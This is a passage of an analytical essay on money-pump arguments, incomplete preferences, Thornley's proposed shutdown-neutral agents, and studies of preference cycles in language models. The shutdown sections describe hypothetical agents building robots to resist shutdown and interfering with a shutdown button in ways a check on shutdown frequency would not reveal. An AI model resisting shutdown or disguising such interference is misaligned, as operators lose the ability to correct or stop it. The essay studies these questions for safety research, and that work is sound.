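Gustafsson thinks that choosing against one's own preferences is irrational, and that an agent that changes its preferences to avoid the pump has conceded that the old ones were faulty. An agent built to always keep to its plans would still not lose the penny, but it would need a way to choose a plan when every cup is worse than some other cup.

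Petersen's rule can't provide one, because Strong Maximality eliminates all three cups. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference. Another rule that Gustafsson discusses rejects an option only if some alternative is better than that option and better than everything that option beats. This rule allows the agent to plan for any of the three cups but not to pay for the cup it already has.

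The agent might also avoid the money pump by caring about how it got its coffee. Having one lump and a penny less would then be a different outcome if the agent had paid the penny needlessly. But if any difference can make two outcomes distinct, no series of choices is inconsistent, as Shah shows with utility functions over histories.

Gustafsson proposes treating outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. For example, someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are not cyclic if staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case. Gustafsson does not think it is reasonable to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped.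 This limits what a rational agent may care about, but training might give an AI concerns that no rational agent would have.

### Intransitive preferences without a circle of strict preferences

An agent can violate transitivity without preferring each option to the next in a circle. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump does not cover these cases. For example, another coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one.

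Gustafsson's method is to use small charges to turn these preferences into a cycle. Add a charge of 1 cent to the cup with two lumps and 3 cents to the cup with three. If the better taste is worth more than 3 cents, the coffee drinker prefers

- three lumps less 3 cents to one lump, because it tastes better
- one lump to two lumps less 1 cent, because they taste the same and it is cheaper
- two lumps less 1 cent to three lumps less 3 cents, for the same reason.

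The pump that works on agents with foresight will now work on this person too.

Two of these steps require that even a cent breaks a tie. If the coffee drinker had preferential gaps instead of being indifferent, a cent might make no difference, and the argument would then fail. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity therefore depends on completeness, as does Gustafsson's version using gambles.

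An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. A trader could try to exploit this by first letting it choose between A and C. If it chose C, the trader would charge it a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. The agent would end up with A but two pennies poorer. But an agent that knew about these offers could foresee this, so it would take A at the start and pay nothing.

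Petersen's proofs do not require transitivity either. They use a weaker condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference, even if the agent is indifferent at every other step. The agent in the last example meets this condition because the gap between A and C prevents a cycle, but the coffee drinker who cares only about taste does not. An agent meets the condition exactly when one could make its preferences complete and transitive without reversing any it already has.

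Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for this weaker condition that does not assume completeness. An agent that violates Suzumura's condition can be money-pumped even if it plans ahead, while one that satisfies it can use Petersen's rule to avoid losses. Gustafsson and Petersen still disagree about whether an agent may rationally have preferential gaps, because they disagree about whether it may take its past choices into account.

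### Gambles with more than one stage

An agent with complete, acyclic preferences may also lose money if it violates independence, even if it has foresight. In an example from Gustafsson, someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million.

Suppose this person has a ticket that gives them a 2/3 chance of reaching a second round, where they have a 1/2 chance of winning $3 million. The ticket is worth a 1/3 chance of $3 million overall. A trader will offer them a certain $1 million in place of the second round if they reach it. They know that they would accept, which would turn their ticket into a 2/3 chance of $1 million. They like that less, so they pay the trader $1 now not to make the offer. They could have kept the original gamble for nothing by refusing the offer when it came. (Yudkowsky's switch, by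 contrast, catches only people who don't look ahead.)

This argument does not assume completeness either, and it is a problem for Thornley's neutral agent. Before a coin toss, that agent would build a cheap robot to resist shutdown on its behalf, but once the coin had landed, it would refuse to pay for resistance. Suppose someone gives the agent such a robot, along with the right to cancel it later. The robot will spend a little of the agent's money if it has to act. The agent can foresee that it would cancel the robot to save the money, so it may pay to give up the right to cancel.

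Petersen's results for cases involving chance do not seem to protect the neutral agent from this. They assume that an agent judges a plan by averaging over its possible outcomes, but the neutral agent deliberately ignores the probability of an early shutdown. An agent can therefore have harmless gaps in its preferences between outcomes and still lose money because of how it treats probabilities.

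### Remembering what you turned down

Petersen's and Thornley's rules both make an agent's choices depend on its past. Two agents with identical preferences could each have the wedding album and the option to swap it for the egg minus a dollar. The agent that started with the egg must refuse, while the one that has always had the album may accept. An observer would therefore need to know an agent's history, as well as its preferences and current options, to tell which choices it will allow itself.

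The agent that refuses the swap uses its past to choose between options only when its preferences don't settle the matter, and this saves it a dollar. People sometimes object that this is a sunk-cost fallacy, but someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket does something they would rather not do.

In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a reader of Gustafsson's book asks why anyone would assume that an agent can't look at the whole series of offers and stick to a good plan. This is a good question about agents with incomplete preferences, but memory alone is not enough for agents with cyclic preferences to avoid losses, because the coffee drinker can remember the plan and still prefer to abandon it.

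An AI assistant with no memory of past conversations would not know that it had given up the egg yesterday, and might accept the egg minus a dollar today. It could avoid this loss without memory by only swapping what it has for something it prefers. But if it judged each offer separately, it would then refuse to swap the egg for the album, even when it could next swap the album for the egg plus a dollar.

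Keeping a record would solve this problem, and one line describing the plan would often be enough. However, an assistant that keeps a full record will gradually collect a long list of options it will no longer accept. Some critics suspect that an agent with a long enough list will behave as if its preferences were complete.

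## Would an agent complete its own preferences?

An agent might also deliberately close its preferential gaps if it expected to do better without them. Even if it can avoid losses in a series of trades, it might gain by filling in its missing preferences before the trading starts.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The argument that an agent would gain by completing its preferences grew out of a way of describing incomplete ones. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. They won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Someone who was indifferent between the two would make either trade if it were free, but this person behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both have to approve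 any change.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. Some sets of preferences need more than two members.

The committee keeps what it has when its members disagree, whereas Thornley's agents choose at random between options when they prefer neither. Much of the later dispute depends on this difference.

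Wentworth's main real-world example was a market. Traders make only the deals that suit them, so a market also behaves as if everyone in it had a veto, and its decisions can depend on who owns what. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares describes a market where a mushroom costs three peppers. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. It accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does, although the market price is the same in both cases.

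Soares doubted that clever traders would tolerate their own vetoes. Suppose a market gets two offers. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers overall and Bob would have broken even. Alice could then have given Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

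Alice and Bob don't even need to pay each other. Suppose they know they will get one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, both can expect to get much richer.

Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus do not make side deals about energy, and that traders in real markets often coordinate badly. Soares agreed about the pancreas, since his claim was about capable agents that want more resources and look for ways to get them.

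### The pizza contract

Wentworth came to think that Soares was right. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell work through the argument with themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

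They could therefore sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The committee now ranks all five pizzas, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This contract may be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they will get a single offer. There is a 20% chance that they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and an 80% chance that they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. David would then give way four times as often as John. They can fix this by randomizing, when they sign, whether David gives up his veto.

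| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives up his veto, David has a 1 in 4 chance of doing so | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as it was without a contract. The contract only replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both of them prefer. A suitable pair of probabilities exists for other mixes of offers too, because the chance of anchovy rises smoothly as John gives way more often and falls smoothly as David does.

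Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, as do the Fabergé egg, the egg plus a dollar and the wedding album. Any preferential gap that survives a small improvement to one option therefore makes an agent's preferences strongly incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent with such preferences can always improve its prospects, by its own standards, by filling in some of the missing preferences, at random if necessary.

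If no three options fit the pattern, the agent can sort its options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a consistent ranking between groups. Numbering the groups by rank produces a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell therefore argue that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because unless bargaining breaks down, the agent will always have another contract worth signing until it maximises utility.

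A utility function of this kind only ranks pizzas. It doesn't show that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, so an agent could complete its preferences this way and still violate independence. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

### Does a planner need a contract?

The committee in the example considers future trades when it signs the contract, but not when it vetoes a swap. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argued that the committee needs a contract only because its veto is short-sighted. Under his alternative rule, an agent never carries out a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. If such an agent has mushroom and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will make both swaps.

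An agent that cannot see ahead will miss the pepperoni without ever knowing it could have had it, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change. Thornley compares missing the pepperoni to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth answered that an agent might think ahead perfectly well and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley responded that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose the committee has mushroom, and someone offers it anchovy. If there is a 60% chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, planning to make both swaps gives David an average of 2.4 and John an average of 2.2. Both do better than with mushroom, so the committee should accept the anchovy. If the chance is only 30%, John's average is 1.6, below the 2 he gets from mushroom. The committee then has no preference between the gamble and the mushroom, and it may choose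 either without violating its own standards.

The same reasoning applies to the contract itself. In the 20% and 80% example, having no contract gives David and John less than the random contract does, so an agent that compares whole plans at the start would never follow the plan of vetoing everything. Francis and Gustafsson would agree, since on their principle an agent must prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. Petersen argues that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule for choosing between whole plans, can never expect to do better by its own standards if it commits to something else, so the contract would give it nothing it doesn't already have.

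That leaves the agent with no reason to complete its preferences, but it may have no reason to keep the gaps either. An agent that prefers the egg to the album will usually resist attempts to reverse that preference, as Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity implies. But if the agent has a gap between them and someone gives it a preference for the egg, its later self will choose the egg, which it would have been content with anyway. Thornley accepted that this was a serious problem, since nothing in the agent's preferences protects the gaps that are supposed to keep it safe. He suggested training the agent to value keeping its present pattern of preferences, but said he would not want to rely on that.

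Developers, or the training process, could also fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest here, because a far-sighted designer may be choosing preferences for a system that will act short-sightedly. But a designer who wants the agent to have gaps can accept a little waste or teach the agent to plan. A fixed preference also doesn't always reduce the waste. Suppose a short-sighted agent is equally likely to face two situations. In one, choosing the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. In the other, choosing the egg would lead to an offer of the album plus a dollar. Whether the agent always chooses the egg, always chooses the album or tosses a coin, it will miss the better offer half the time.

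### Are there any bargainers?

A contract also requires members who can agree on its terms. Suppose John thinks that 80% of the offers will be anchovy for mushroom, while David thinks that 80% will be pepperoni for anchovy. Each expects to make most of the concessions. With the utilities in the table, John will sign only if David's probability of giving up his veto is more than twice John's, and David will sign only if it is less than half of John's, so no contract satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, since people who disagree about the odds can usually find a bet that both like.

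Bargaining can also fail because it takes effort or because some members know things the others don't. One reader cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem from economics, which implies that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation will sometimes miss deals that would benefit them both. Private information seems a bigger obstacle for a market than for a single AI, whose parts may share the same beliefs and memory.

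A single AI may not contain any bargainers. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen pointed out that building a group of agents is different from building one agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth thought the two cases would have the same result, because the single agent could commit itself to whatever the group's members would have agreed to, though he had not worked through the mathematics. Another commenter added that an agent might notice that its preferences could be divided among such members, and trade one possible completion against another. But the agent would need to gain something from the trade, and an agent that plans well already has those gains.

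*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) questions whether AI systems can resolve gaps in their own preferences the way people do. Its example is Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the fight. If he thinks it over and decides to fight, he changes what he cares about and becomes a somewhat different person. The paper takes it as fact that no known technology lets an AI system change its objectives with similar autonomy. Some systems modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people have written.

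But filling a gap may take much less than that. An assistant could save an instruction for its later self to trade mushroom for anchovy, which would work as well as a new preference for as long as the assistant followed it.

### Trammelling

Even if the agent never decides to complete its preferences, its rule for avoiding losses might complete them anyway. Petersen calls this trammelling: over many choices, an agent with preferential gaps might come to behave as if its preferences were complete. An owner who swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the egg minus a dollar has in practice acquired a preference for the album over the egg minus a dollar. After enough choices, the owner might have a preference between almost any two options.

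Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows what choices are coming, or at least how likely they are. Following Bradley, he distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what it actually chooses. Imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are some distance away in opposite directions. Once it has started towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water. In the same way, an agent that picks one of several permitted plans will act predictably from then on, but only because it is carrying out a plan it chose arbitrarily.

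Wentworth was not reassured. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, the trammelling has happened all at once instead of gradually. The pizza contract shows what he had in mind. Suppose an agent with David's and John's utility functions picks the plan in the last row of the table. Counting David's score twice and John's once gives

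- mushroom: (2 × 1) + 2 = 4
- pepperoni: (2 × 2) + 3 = 7
- anchovy: (2 × 3) + 1 = 7.

An agent that maximised this total would always swap mushroom for anchovy, and wouldn't mind whether it swapped anchovy for pepperoni, so it could behave in exactly the same way. More generally, if an agent can randomise among a finite number of plans, any plan that no other plan beats will maximise some weighted total of its utility functions.

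Petersen replied that one choice cannot show that an agent's preferences are complete. Suppose an agent can have the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, and it picks the album. Offered the same three options tomorrow, it might pick the egg plus a dollar, but it would never pick the plain egg. Adding a dollar to the album would not make the agent always pick the album, so the agent is not merely indifferent.

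Suppose an agent swaps an egg for an album, swaps the album back for the egg, and then refuses the album plus a dollar. Thornley gave this pattern as an example of behaviour that complete preferences don't allow. A reader replied that someone who liked the egg best could have done the same thing after taking a pointless detour. Both seem to be right about different things. The gaps in the agent's preferences are real, and someone who could run the agent many times from the same starting point would see them. But a deployed agent goes through its history only once, so for anyone relying on it to behave safely, the plan it picks may matter more than the plans it could have picked.

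### When the agent meets something unforeseen

The argument about the mule does not apply when an agent meets an option it had never considered, because the agent cannot have planned for it. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg, believing the choice is final, and then someone unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. To avoid regretting its first choice, the agent has to refuse. Petersen concedes that this closes a gap in the agent's preferences, and he tries to work out how far the process can go.

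If the surprise only reveals more choices among outcomes that were already available, the agent won't close any gaps in its preferences. Its earlier choice will have led it to an outcome it finds acceptable, and that outcome will still be acceptable when it discovers the new choices.

If new outcomes appear, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close, but Petersen proves that others never do. The proof divides the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but not two from different classes. However often new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. These include the best outcome in each class, because the agent can never have turned down anything better.

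For example, suppose an agent can have a short, medium or long run and collects coins in each. It prefers more coins when two runs are the same length, and has no preference between runs of different lengths. If the best short run available has 3 coins, the best medium run 5 and the best long run 8, the agent can always choose freely among those three. If it has already turned down the short run with 3 coins, it might lose its freedom to choose between a short run with 2 and the long run with 8, but it has no reason to want the worse short run.

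This result suits Thornley's proposal well, because lifespans divide outcomes into classes in this way. But the result does not cover every agent with incomplete preferences. For example, David and John can compare mushroom with sausage, and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy, so their pizzas do not divide into separate classes. Petersen also left out cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events, although he expected the conclusions to be much the same.

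### Which gaps would close, and in which direction

It would matter a great deal if an AI system settled its preferences between early and late shutdown, but hardly at all if it settled its preferences between eggs and albums. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth argues that the behaviour people want from a shutdown button implies that the agent's preferences are incomplete. The agent should use resources to get better results both if the button is pressed and if it isn't, but never to change whether it is pressed. He also argues that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, which makes the problem harder.

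Completing its preferences would make the agent always resist shutdown if it came to count every coin equally, whatever the length of the run, and longer runs contained more coins. A contract between the two sides of the gap could have a stranger result. For example, suppose that half the time the agent is heading for an early shutdown with 1 coin, but could block the button and collect 6 coins in a longer run. The other half, it is heading for a late shutdown with 5 coins, but could press the button itself and finish early with 3.

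| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 1 coin (50% chance) | 5 coins (50% chance) |
| Interferes every time | 3 coins (50% chance) | 6 coins (50% chance) |

Interfering leaves the overall chance of an early shutdown at 50%, but improves the result for both short and long runs. A committee member that cared only about short runs and one that cared only about long runs would both agree to it. The agent would then sometimes prevent shutdown and sometimes cause it, and its operators would never get the outcome they chose. Checking only how often the agent shut down would not reveal the interference.

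Before it knows which situation it will face, Thornley's proposed neutral agent would also favour interfering, because 3 is more than 1 and 6 is more than 5. It would do so even if each act of interference used up half a coin. Once it is in one of the situations, however, interfering can only change how long it runs. It doesn't value that, so it would refuse to give up half a coin for it.

The danger therefore depends on whether the agent can bind its later self. Trammelling alone cannot do this because, as Thornley points out, it turns gaps into preferences but never reverses a preference the agent already has. When this agent decides, it already prefers to save the half coin. An unbreakable contract, a helper that acts on its behalf, or a habit of always sticking to its original plan could overcome that preference. The robot that the agent builds before its coin toss is one such commitment.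 An agent that only broke ties by remembering what it had turned down would be safer here than one that always followed its original plan.

### Is an agent without gaps simpler to build?

Some people think that gaps in preferences will be rare, whether or not agents would close them, because an agent with complete preferences is simpler. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that even an agent with infinitely many gaps is very close to one with none, since it lacks only a fairly simple function for breaking ties, and the choice of function is unlikely to matter much. To keep an agent's preferences incomplete, its makers would have to leave out any such function, and the agent would have to never acquire one.

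A single score is easy to write down, and an agent that maximises one doesn't need to remember its past choices. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a record of those choices, or a plan, to avoid giving away money. If the two agents were equally useful, developers with no particular reason to want gaps would probably build the simpler one.

Filling a gap in an agent's preferences takes more than breaking a tie. If its preferences are incomplete, Thornley's fact-finding agent ranks its six possible short runs by the number of facts found, and its six long runs the same way, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. There are 924 ways to merge these two rankings into one without ties. At one extreme, the agent prefers a long run with no facts to a short run with five, so it would give up all five to stay on. At the other extreme, it would give up five facts to shut down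 early. The two merged rankings may be equally simple, but the difference matters greatly to anyone who may need to shut the agent down.

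## What measurements of current AI systems show

If capable agents tend to repair their preferences, or if developers find agents with complete preferences easier to build, newer language models should contradict themselves less than older ones. Researchers can check this by giving models thousands of choices. They can also interrupt a model during a task to see whether it stops.

### Do more capable models choose in circles less often?

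In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which they preferred. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. But the models only had to name an outcome, and their answers had no consequences.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the options they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, and it picked one question from each pair and answered it. Most of the 200 questions came from Quora. In another experiment, a model chose between work tasks from different parts of the economy and had to start on the one it picked.

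Wang and colleagues then estimated how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose between each pair at random would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

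Part of this trend arises because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of what it is. The options were in random order, so a model with this habit chose almost at random and produced many cycles. Leaving out the models with the strongest habits weakened the correlation to −0.60 among the 14 that remained. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could easily be chance. On the work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, and there was no longer a clear trend.

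Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the concern is exploitation, since a trader who controlled the order of the options could lead a model that favours the first option through any cycle of trades. But a model that stops favouring the first option has not necessarily reconciled any conflicting aims.

Fewer cycles may also mean only that a model follows its ranking more reliably. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and in each pair it picks the higher option with probability *q*. If the choices are independent, it produces a cycle with probability

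q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

This is 24% if *q* is 0.6, almost as high as for random choices, and 9% if *q* is 0.9. The ranking is perfectly transitive in both cases. More capable models had stronger preferences in these experiments, which probably accounts for some of the fall in cycles.

Little in these preferences would lead a model to seek power. The models liked to answer questions that resembled what they wrote when free to write anything, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They were also more inclined to choose the shorter version of a job when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. These are preferences about what to do next, like those of Shah's agent that earns points for its actions, so a model could have all of them without caring whether it was running next week.

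### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether noise around a single ranking could explain a model's cyclic preferences. They had seven open-weight models make four kinds of comparison, with 50 items in each: which US city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. They presented every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

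If a model's choices come from a single ranking, and the same kind of random noise affects every item, the choices must obey strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further above C than B is. GPT-OSS 20B's choices broke this rule. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

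In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by a single ranking with random noise. They persisted when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed, so a habit of picking the first option cannot fully explain them.

The researchers then tried describing a model as having several transitive rankings and picking one at random before each choice. As with the three drives that vote, cycles can appear even though none of the rankings contains one. This description often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 2 for a model that uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 for one that uses them 90% and 10% of the time. An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure did not settle on reliably.

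| | Whom to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

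These rankings may come from gaps in a model's information rather than from rival values, or shards. OLMo has nearly five rankings of city populations, a subject on which there is a right answer. Its choices may be based on accurate population figures for some cities and on how famous the city is for others. Gemma 3 has only one ranking on three of the tasks, but its choices there still break the rule, so its cycles must come from something other than multiple rankings. Chawla and colleagues say that they are describing how models behave, not what happens inside them.

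The number of rankings also doesn't rise or fall consistently with capability. Gemma 4, which is newer and larger than Gemma 3, has one ranking of people to sacrifice, while Gemma 3 has about two. But Gemma 4 has about three rankings of jokes, compared with one for Gemma 3.

### How averaging can hide a cycle

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used models on seven moral principles, including loyalty, sanctity and not causing physical harm. A model read about two violations and had to choose the worse one. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all.

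In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices weakly fitted a single ranking, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked principle at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in 6. A mixture of several rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets.

Reversing the order of the two violations, a morally irrelevant change, altered the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad in Grok's ranking.

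Much of this disorder disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had transitive rankings, which were nearly identical, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of the four, the average ranking did not match the model's choices in any single set.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. The table gives the probability that a model picks the first option named in each column.

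| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three preferences flip when the order is reversed. Averaged over the two orders, however, it ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle.

Any study that pools choices this way could make a model look more consistent than it is. Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to choices made under several wordings and in both orders, so pooling might also affect their results. Some of those rankings may reflect a particular wording rather than a distinct set of values.

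Wasson and colleagues read each model's choice from the first token of its answer, before the model could reason. A model that reasons first may choose differently, and perhaps more consistently.

Models' choices are also much more coherent when the options are easier to compare. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments described only by their expected return and risk. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected options that were worse in both respects. However, moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model put on it, and adding a plainly inferior third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the other two.

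### Why forced choices cannot reveal gaps

These experiments all measure cycles and noise. None of them can show whether a model has preferential gaps, because a forced choice between A and B leaves no way to record a lack of preference. Buchanan and Foster report a measure called completeness, but it is the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, so a model could get a perfect score and still have a preferential gap between every pair of investments.

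Repeating the choice doesn't show whether a model's preferences are incomplete. Suppose a model picks the Fabergé egg over the wedding album half the time, and picks the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time. If it has a single noisy ranking, it must also pick the egg plus a dollar over the album at least 95% of the time. If it does so only half the time, it might have a gap in its preferences and be choosing at random. But two complete rankings, one with the album at the top and one with the album at the bottom, would produce the same choices if the model used each half the time.

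Letting the model keep what it has would be more informative. A model might refuse to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, refuse to swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and still readily swap the plain egg for the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's committee, in which every member has a veto, would behave like this, whereas a model that picked a ranking at random would make each of the refused swaps about half the time. Even this test would miss an agent that settles its gaps by tossing a coin. (The experiments that train models to have no preference between short and long runs also rely on forced choices, but there the researchers know which gap they are trying to create.)

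### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of inconsistency. Sohl-Dickstein, whose survey had suggested that smarter entities are less coherent, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when the model's results vary but are right on average.

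For a coding task with one pass-or-fail test, the arithmetic is simple. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose a model passes with probability *p*. Then

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = 1 − p
- error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A model that passes nine times in ten therefore has an error incoherence of 90% on this task. Over many such tasks, error incoherence is the chance that a failed run would pass if repeated.

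Variation between runs has very little to do with the axioms. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences may make exactly the same choices every day, while an archer with one clear goal and shaky hands will hit different spots from shot to shot.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, though both groups were about equally accurate. This suggests the pattern is not just a result of harder questions taking longer.

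As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they may have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

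Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias, so it also reduced error incoherence. Averaging is easy for exam questions but often impossible when an agent takes actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues concluded, as Sohl-Dickstein had after the survey, that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents. They also argued that very few of the ways a complex system could behave involve optimising for anything, so a system is unlikely to do so unless people put considerable effort into making it.

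An online essay, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes most of this (Anthropic is the AI company that ran the research programme). Even a tiny error can consist almost entirely of variance. By the arithmetic above, a model that passes every test 99.9% of the time has an error incoherence of 99.9%, yet it would be very good at carrying out a harmful plan. A rock has an error incoherence of zero because it always does the same thing. The essay also points out that error incoherence fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments as models grew. Like optimisers, systems that write grammatical English are rare, but training produces such systems because developers work hard to get them.

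One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligent systems. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the link between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and call the finding about long reasoning their most robust. They note that they could measure error only where they knew the right answer. If a model had a hidden goal, these tests would probably not reveal it.

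### Longer and longer tasks

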